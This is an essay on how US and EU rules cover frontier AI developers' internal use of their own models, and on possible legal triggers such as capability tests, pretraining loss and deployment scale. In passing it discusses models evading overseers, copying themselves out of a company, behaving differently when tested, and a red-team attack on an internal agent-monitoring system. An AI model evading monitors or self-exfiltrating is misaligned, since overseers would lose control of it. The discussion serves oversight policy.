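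The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the interval before release to lengthen. Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a release takes a lot of work that doesn't help a developer's own research, such as building misuse filters, preparing cloud partners and training the model to make slides. Even an interval of fixed length matters more as progress speeds up. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, holding back its newest methods for three months gives a developer an advantage over its public products equivalent to having about 1.3 times the training compute. If it falls tenfold a year, the advantage is about 1.8 times.

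Internal use also carries different risks. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an agent that does AI research may have permission to launch a training run. It may also have permission to change the company's code and call other agents. Delaney and colleagues add that staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview that it used the model more autonomously than any earlier one.

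### How much of the work AI does

Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Anthropic was less specific in its August 2026 risk report. It said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, and that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

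Anthropic has also reported a much larger number. Its staff put their average productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about four times, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. The two figures are compatible, because research also depends on things that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose half the time a project takes is staff work and the other half is waiting. If AI makes the staff work four times faster, the whole project goes

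1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times faster

In the system card describing its safety testing of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model to be well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers. Anthropic also found that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends.

OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

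These figures are hard to compare because a share of code, a survey of staff and a company's judgement of its own pace measure different things, and because each company chose what to publish. To know whether AI research was accelerating, a regulator would need the same measure from every developer at regular intervals, which neither California nor New York requires.

### Three gaps in the rules

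Kwon and Casper of MIT compared the rules in the EU, California and New York with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found that the rules leave it unclear when internal use is covered, check compliance at fixed moments although internal systems keep changing, and give regulators few ways to find out what is happening. They trace these problems to product-safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it.

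The clearest case of uncertain scope in California's SB 53 is the undefined word "extensively". A large developer's published safety framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Extensive use could begin when 50 researchers get the model, when 5,000 engineers do, or when agents built on it start working overnight without supervision, and these could be months apart. The ambiguity matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because it affects only the timing of this review. The duties to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries to the state do not depend on how extensive the use is.

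The federal bill has a larger gap because it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying a model without complying could therefore never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

Fixed checks suit products released in versions, but a company's staff can fine-tune an internal model on the company's code, connect it to new tools and copy it into variants for different jobs within a few weeks. SB 53 leaves each developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. If the developer treats each week's change as minor, the model it uses in March may be very different from the one it assessed in January, even though no single change required an update.

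California's quarterly summaries shorten the delay only slightly. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If a developer sends a summary every 91 days and starts using a new model at a random point in that cycle, 42 days before announcing it, the chance that a summary falls due before the announcement is 42/91, or about 46%. The state would therefore be slightly more likely than not to first learn of the model from the public announcement.

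Regulators' lack of information about internal models is the hardest gap to close. When a company sells a model, regulators can learn what it can do from customers, journalists and competitors, but an internal model has no outside users. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. SB 53 does not require covered developers to register, so California relies on companies to identify themselves.

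### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 has the most specific rule on internal use in force in the United States. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES lists these summaries alongside incident reports on its reporting page.

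Because of the word "any", this provision requires only a quarterly summary of whatever assessments the developer has made, not a new assessment each quarter. The duty to assess comes from the developer's own framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and which the developer must then follow. The framework must cover the risk that a model gets around its overseers, a requirement that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) links to growing concern about AI systems evading the controls meant to govern them. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A developer could promise one assessment for each new generation of models, and would then have nothing new to summarize in most quarters.

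Few people will see the summaries. The statute restricts access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from California's public records law. Kwon and Casper say the office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but the provision they cite, as reproduced by AGORA, covers only incident reports and reports from employees. The office's annual public report, due from January 2027, also covers only incidents. Legislators trying to judge whether the law works may therefore never learn what the summaries contain.

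An earlier version of the bill would have required more public disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries. Amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

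Nobody outside the company checks a summary before it reaches the state, and the developer does not have to attach test results, methods or incident logs. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. However, a state official who has only the summary is unlikely to notice a violation. An employee is the person most likely to correct the record. Whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

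The duty also depends on the compute threshold and the revenue test. The second company from the first section, whose unreleased model was trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, must publish a framework that covers internal use and send summaries to the state. The first company, whose 50,000 agents are built on a smaller model, has to do neither. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are also below the threshold, so the company need not send California a summary of its own use of those models, however heavily it uses them.

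The revenue test is meant to spare small companies, but it can also exempt a well-funded developer that uses its models only internally. Delaney and colleagues note that developers may never release some models, and cite the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Suppose a start-up of this kind has raised billions of dollars from investors, sells nothing and trains a model with 5×10^26 FLOP. Because it has no revenue, it is not a large frontier developer unless it belongs to a larger group, so it does not have to send summaries. It would have to report critical safety incidents and little else.

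### New York and Illinois

Delaney and colleagues describe the text of New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical to that of California's law, including the summaries every three months, the word "extensively" and the option to propose another schedule. The Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

New York's main improvement is registration. As Kwon and Casper explain, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The state will therefore know which companies to ask, even if they have released nothing, but it will not learn from these filings which internal models they have or what those models can do. Kwon and Casper also found no whistleblower protections like California's in the Act, though they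 read it before its amendment in March.

Illinois instead addresses verification, through a yearly independent audit that starts in 2028. If a developer's framework covers internal use, as California and New York require, an auditor could check whether the company followed it. But the auditor's right to see unredacted versions covers only published documents, so it does not clearly extend to confidential summaries.

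### Whether the EU Act covers a model nobody sells

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use. The dispute matters most for models that a developer never intends to release, because a developer that plans to sell a model in the EU must comply by the time it goes on sale and will usually start earlier.

The argument that the Act doesn't cover models used only internally rests on the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which defines the providers that the Act applies to. It covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them "into service", and Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply for the provider's "own use". For general-purpose models, however, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, which suggests that the legislators left out internal use of models. The law firm Quinn Emanuel likewise describes a provider as someone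 who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, which means making it available for the first time. On this reading, a company that uses its model only internally isn't a provider.

The case for coverage relies on the difference between a model and a system. In a memorandum for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Matteo Pistillo acknowledges the wording of Article 2(1)(a) but finds at least four readings of the Act that could bring internal deployment within its scope. One of them starts from how staff use a model, which is through a coding tool or a research agent built on it. That tool or agent is an AI system that the company has put into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Kwon and Casper agree,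 and conclude that most internal models in operational use would be covered.

The Act has two exemptions for research, but neither clearly applies to a developer whose agents write production code. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work such as pretraining, but only until the company starts to use the result. Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of a commercial model doesn't qualify.

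A recital helps courts to interpret a law but does not create duties by itself. Recital 97 also contains an exception, under which the duties on models should not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, so the recital favours covering frontier models. The argument for covering smaller models looks weaker, though the boundaries are untested. Andrš considers the question of coverage especially important for AI systems that help to create their own successors.

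Apollo Research summarizes the own-use reading as applying to a developer that makes an internal system available for its own use in the EU. A company that lets only its San Francisco staff use a model would therefore have a better defence than one whose Paris office also uses it.

For models within the Act's scope, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance in another way. The Code defines use to include the signatory's own use. It also requires signatories to assess a model's capacity to automate AI research and to protect against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Its reporting requirement is more specific than anything California requires. The report on each model, which goes to the Commission's AI Office, must describe how the signatory has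 used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

The Code also requires a signatory to update its model report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the model gets access to more tools or uses more inference compute. This requirement applies only to models that are already covered, so it does not make inference compute a trigger for coverage. The signatory also decides whether a change is material.

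The reports may arrive too late to help with internal use, because they are due when a model is placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model the AI Office would mainly receive the company's safety framework, a general description of its processes. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their use of Recital 97. If putting an internal tool into service counts as placing its model on the market, a full model report should be due then too. A developer has a strong incentive to take the opposite view, and would learn whether it was right only if the AI Office challenged it.

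The AI Office has had the power to demand documents since August, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* explains. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked how providers prevent theft of their models, what access outside evaluators get and how providers monitor use once a model is public, according to *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless. If that account is complete, only the question about theft bears much on unreleased models, and the office has not yet tested the dispute over scope.

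### Risk reports without the facts of use

The table compares what the state laws and the Code require for a model above the relevant threshold. The European column assumes that the Act covers the model and that its developer has signed the Code.

| Information about internal use | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the risk | Summary of any assessment | Required |
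| Use in building or testing other models | Not required | Description required |
| Number of agents | Not required | Not specified |
| Tools and permissions | Not required | Update required if new tools materially change capabilities |
| Measured speed-up of research | Not required | Not specified; the capacity to automate research must be assessed |

A developer may mention any of these in a risk assessment, and a thorough developer would. But California's requirement appears to allow a summary that states only that the company considers the risk low. An official reading such a summary could not tell whether the company has a hundred engineers using a coding assistant or agents designing most of the experiments for its next model.

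Delaney and colleagues have drafted a fuller standard meant to satisfy all three sets of rules. A report would present evidence on whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, and whether a malicious employee does. They suggest including the share of the company's programming tasks that the model can complete, the compute used for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, and spending on inference for AI research compared with researchers' salaries. Charnock and colleagues would also ask how long agents usually run without human direction and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

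Delaney and colleagues would also require a developer to report on any internal system riskier than its public ones, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes its behaviour harder to predict. This would cover a helpful-only version of a model already on sale, as well as a strong model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP, which falls below California's threshold. But the developer would judge the risk itself, and outsiders would find that judgment even harder to check than a FLOP count.

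### Secrecy, security and burden

Charnock and colleagues discuss objections that developers could raise to reporting more, including commercial secrecy. The share of compute that a company devotes to internal models reveals its research strategy, and competitors may learn of a new training run from a sudden change in that share, long before the model is released. Competitors who learn that a rival has moved compute to internal research may also speed up their own research.

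Charnock and colleagues answer that the public could get general or delayed figures while regulators and trusted outsiders get the details. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have inspectors from the regulator on site, and that drug companies submit detailed, commercially valuable trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Kwon and Casper concede that a similar arrangement for AI would need secure facilities and expert staff, which take time to build.

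California already keeps the summaries confidential, which largely answers the secrecy objection. Secrecy may be a reason to withhold them from the public, but not to give the state so little information. Anthropic has published an estimate of how much an unreleased model increased its staff's productivity, which suggests that developers don't consider every such figure a vital secret.

Security is a better reason for leaving some things out. A detailed account of access controls and monitoring would help a dishonest employee, or a misbehaving model that managed to read it. Delaney and colleagues would therefore put material on insider threats in a separate confidential annex, much as companies rarely publish penetration test results. A state office that holds such an annex also becomes a target for theft. A thief would gain a lot from a description of who can copy the weights, but hardly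 anything from the number of agents or the average length of an unsupervised run.

Too much secrecy can also leave weaknesses unfixed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. So an outside expert could examine such a system closely and give the company information it needed without making the details public.

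Developers can also object to the workload. Internal models change constantly, and difficult agent tests need a lot of compute and careful preparation. Charnock and colleagues would require tests only for major updates or when 90 days have passed since the last test, and note that developers already run many of the same tests for public releases. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer reuse recent results and report only on the riskiest of several similar models. They would also require a full update within 14 days when a change undermines the previous case for safety, which is much more demanding than anything in SB 53. A company with dozens of experimental models could need to do substantial work just to decide when a change requires an update.

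Charnock and colleagues accept that they cannot fully answer a concern about reputation, since a regulator may dislike what it learns. But the report is supposed to reveal facts that could alarm an official, such as that nobody reviews most changes to a training pipeline.

### Delaying internal use

The state laws let a developer keep using a model while it prepares its summary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days under the proposed law, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself.

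Patel would also require that the public have had access to a model for at least 90 days before the developer uses it to help build its successor. Outsiders could then study the model directly instead of relying on a confidential summary. Patel answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that a model the company cannot trust with customers is even more dangerous when it develops the next generation of AI.

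That reply is persuasive if the worry is that the model will act against its developer. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The reply is less persuasive about misuse, because a company can reasonably trust a few hundred vetted researchers with a model that it would not offer to millions of strangers. Patel argues that monitors too weak to catch a customer building a bioweapon could not catch rogue agents in a data centre either, but a company might be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

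To enforce either waiting period, a regulator would need to know when the developer finished training the model and when the developer first used it for research. SB 53 does not require developers to report either date.

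## Capability evaluations as a trigger

A law can also make a developer's duties depend on what its models can do. An evaluator tests a model for a dangerous ability, and if the score reaches a level fixed in advance, the developer must report to the state, add safeguards or delay the model's use. Some developers already follow voluntary rules of this kind. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, they name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and tie decisions about development and release to test results. To measure that ability, an evaluator might ask novices to simulate the work with and without the model and compare how often they succeed.

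### Turning an ability into a duty

Automating AI research is a useful example because a developer can benefit from it without selling the model. Suppose a statute covers any system that completes at least half of a set of AI research tasks that each take a skilled person about 40 hours (a "50% time horizon" of 40 hours). An approved evaluator would test each system before the developer's staff start using it widely, and again every 90 days. If a system meets the threshold, the developer would have two weeks to report how many agents it runs and what they may do, and would have to let an outsider check how it monitors them.

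This rule could cover the company in the first section that runs 50,000 research agents, even though its model is below California's threshold. The evaluator would test the agents as the company runs them, with their reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools. The source of the ability would not matter, whether it was pretraining, a larger teacher model or 50 million tokens of inference. A company whose larger model did not show the ability in the test would have no duties under the rule, however much compute it had used.

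A ballot initiative drafted in California has a similar design. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would create a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research in the state, exceed certain size thresholds and control systems above a capability threshold. The commission would set the capability threshold, certify independent evaluators and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a system's capabilities. The office expected this to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the regulated companies would generally pay.

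The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out. The think tank wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. A definition that follows the frontier stays current, but it tracks a model's rank rather than its danger. A model that could automate much of AI research in 2026 might fall outside the definition by 2028 because its rivals had moved ahead, even though it was no safer than before.

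Whether today's models would pass a test of AI research depends heavily on which parts of research the test covers. In a METR pilot, participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Models do well at work like this, where a computer can easily check the result. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes more judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work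 and none met its standard for an employee, although two of them lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score.

A test made up of checkable tasks would therefore trigger the duty earlier than one that also requires judgement, which makes it the better choice for an early warning. Research can speed up a lot while people still choose the questions, so a duty triggered only once models showed good judgement would begin after much of the change had happened.

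### Budget, tools, attempts and retesting

A capability score means little unless the rule also specifies how to run the test. If a law had set the threshold at a time horizon of 8 hours, the best models in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests would have fallen short with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and reached it with 50 million.

Evaluation results also depend on the model's tools and instructions. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for agents that nobody has optimized and for agents with better tools, prompts and supporting software. Evaluators call this kind of improvement elicitation. A developer that wants its model to score low can do little elicitation, so the rule should require the evaluator to use the developer's best internal setup.

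The number of attempts allowed can also decide the result. A system that solves a task 30% of the time falls short of a 50% pass mark if it gets one attempt, but passes if it gets five independent attempts, because at least one succeeds 83% of the time. Allowing five attempts is fair if the developer can check the results automatically, as it can when the task is to speed up a script. If a researcher would have to read all five, a single attempt better reflects how useful the system is.

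A single token limit may also suit some models better than others. METR suggested on 5 December 2026 that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A limit at which one model has stopped improving could cut another off in the middle of its work. Tying the budget to the value of the task would make more sense. Forty hours of a researcher's time at $100 an hour costs $4,000, more than the $2,600 that Epoch AI spent on its 19-day MirrorCode run. A developer would be willing to spend that much on an agent that does the researcher's work, so a test capped at $10 per task would reveal little about internal use.

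Scores also go out of date. According to Newsroom America, METR's original data showed the best models' time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, a developer's best system would have a horizon about 1.7 times (2^(3/4)) as long as the tested system's after 90 days, and eight times as long after a year. If a legislature requires tests every 90 days and wants reports before any system reaches a 40-hour horizon, it should set the passing level at about 24 hours. The evaluator should also retest whenever the developer adds important tools or another round of reinforcement learning, because either could raise the score within days.

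### Where to set the passing level

Time horizons are too imprecise for a sharp cutoff. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value behind a measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. With horizons doubling every four months, such an error would shift the date on which a developer reaches the passing level by almost five months either way.

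Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A trigger requires only a yes or no, so it can work with a ranking. But the legislature still has to decide how much automation is dangerous, because that can't be determined from the scores.

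Anthropic already has a capability threshold for automated research, and outsiders disagree with the company about whether its models have reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed its "early warning threshold". Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version of Anthropic's report was just below a doubling, and the company called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

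If a legal duty had begun at exactly 2, whether it applied would have depended on a 1.5% difference in data held by the company subject to it. A legislature could reduce the effect of small errors by introducing duties in steps, perhaps a short report at 1.5 and an outside audit at 2. A small error near 2 would then change how much a developer has to do, but not whether the law applies.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. METR's research tasks have a similar problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people 8 hours or less. METR has since added much longer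 tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

New tasks are expensive because people must first complete them to show how long they take. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours each would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates would easily cost more than $1 million. Saturation harms a legal trigger less than it harms research, because when every new model passes, every new model comes under the duty, which is the right result if the ability is still dangerous. It becomes a problem when a legislature wants heavier duties for even stronger systems and has no test that distinguishes them.

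### Access to the strongest models

A developer may have dozens of internal model versions, and an evaluator can't run 40-hour tasks on all of them, so a regulator would need a quicker way to choose which ones to test, such as by training compute. Testing only released models would miss the strongest ones. Lifland (2026) noticed in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic's December post mentions an internal model that scored 186.3 on AECI, the company's own version of ECI. Fable 5.2, the best public model, scores 179.4.

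Evaluators who work inside a company still depend on it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In the published version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, its confidence in the results rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

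A statute could give evaluators a right of access and let them send unredacted findings to the regulator. Evaluators would still need enough staff and computing time to use that right. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a low score is weaker evidence of a model's capabilities than a high one.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a measure that avoids several of these problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of n tokens, it is

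loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e^loss if the logarithms are natural. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss.

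On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. These limits would restrict training, but a law could also use loss to trigger a reporting duty.

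A developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning or building an agent. The test is cheap because nobody has to time human experts, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a reasoning budget. Lorica (2026) also observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

The main advantage of loss over a FLOP count is that it reflects better algorithms. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute for this reason. Cotra and Denain found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suspects that the faster decline was mostly OpenAI catching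 up after two years of failing to scale pretraining. The cause makes little difference for a trigger, since the models are better either way.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, agreeing that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argued that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, is easy to game and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning if they used it as a limit. The evidence for the first objection is strong. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

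| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The almost equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built them on one base model. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but scores that rise from 130 to 140.

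*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models whose base models had the same loss. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) happened without any fall in loss. Closed models may behave differently, especially if a limit gave their developers a reason to concentrate on post-training.

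*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit, in which a developer trains a model never to write the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any correct token containing a Z, which makes its loss infinite, but it could still do almost any task. An auditor would notice this trick, but would find it harder to judge whether a developer is cheating if it changes how it splits text into tokens, or adds training data that happens to make the model worse at predicting the test text. Developers also measure loss on different texts, so their current figures aren't comparable, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

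Kaplan's third objection applies mainly to a limit on training. A laboratory that is not allowed to lower its loss has a strong incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could produce less safe results. It could also save up better pretraining methods until the limit is lifted. Larsen and colleagues share the concern about saved-up methods but still think a limit would be better than none. If a developer only has to file a report when it crosses the level, it has much less reason to distort its training.

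The missing reinforcement learning is also a problem for a reporting trigger. Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on capability, which suggests requiring a report when a model's loss is low, but not exempting a model because its loss is high.

### Broad indices and measured speed-ups

Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with several measures, including a capability index for the finished model and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. Kaplan would also test directly whether models can evade safety monitors, and have auditors inside the laboratories verify the results.

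ECI and AECI use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common form, a model's expected score on one benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's general ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Every benchmark provides evidence about the same θ, so an evaluator can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. A regulator could retire saturated tests and add harder ones while keeping the same scale. Such an index reflects gains from reinforcement learning. But it measures general ability, so two models with the same score may differ a lot in how well they do AI research. Anthropic's version also includes internal tests, which outsiders cannot rerun.

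Research speed-up is closer to what regulators want to know about automated research. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

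Even an exact figure for the acceleration would not show how much of it AI had caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would then have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, below a trigger set at 2. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI contributed even that much. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and coding agents were still too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, AI assistance contributed much less than METR thinks.

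Experiments can separate these causes better. METR's pilot assigned models at random, so the difference between 8 hours and 4.4, a speed-up of 1.8 times, probably came from the models rather than the people. But the pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. A statute would have to name the baseline. If it compared each new model with the previous one, a company could speed up by 1.8 times in every generation and never reach a trigger of 2, even though its research would be more than three times as fast after two generations.

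A company-wide speed-up also appears only after staff have used a model for some time. METR needed a year of data to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic. A regulator could use such a figure to decide which companies must report regularly, but not to decide whether a developer may start using a new model. That decision would have to rely on loss or on tests that an evaluator can finish before internal use begins.

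## Deployment scale, agent compute and developer size as triggers

A regulator can also decide which developers to cover without testing any model, by looking at how many people use a developer's models, how much compute its agents consume, or how large it is. Companies already keep much of this information for billing and accounting. The choice of measure matters a lot for internal deployment, because when a developer uses a model only for its own work, the number of customers stays at zero while agent compute and research spending rise.

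### Deployment scale

EU law already takes the number of users into account. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider when deciding whether to designate a model that its provider has not notified, and two of them concern use. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no figure. The other five criteria are the model's parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and results on capability tests.

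Reaching 10,000 business users creates a presumption about market impact but no duties by itself, because the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model. The figure also does not reflect how much each business uses the model, so a law firm that drafts one letter a month counts the same as a software company that runs agents all day.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a more precise measure in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and would have providers above certain thresholds report it every month. A provider can easily count the accounts in its own app, but people who use the model through another company's product are harder to count because that company has the list of users.

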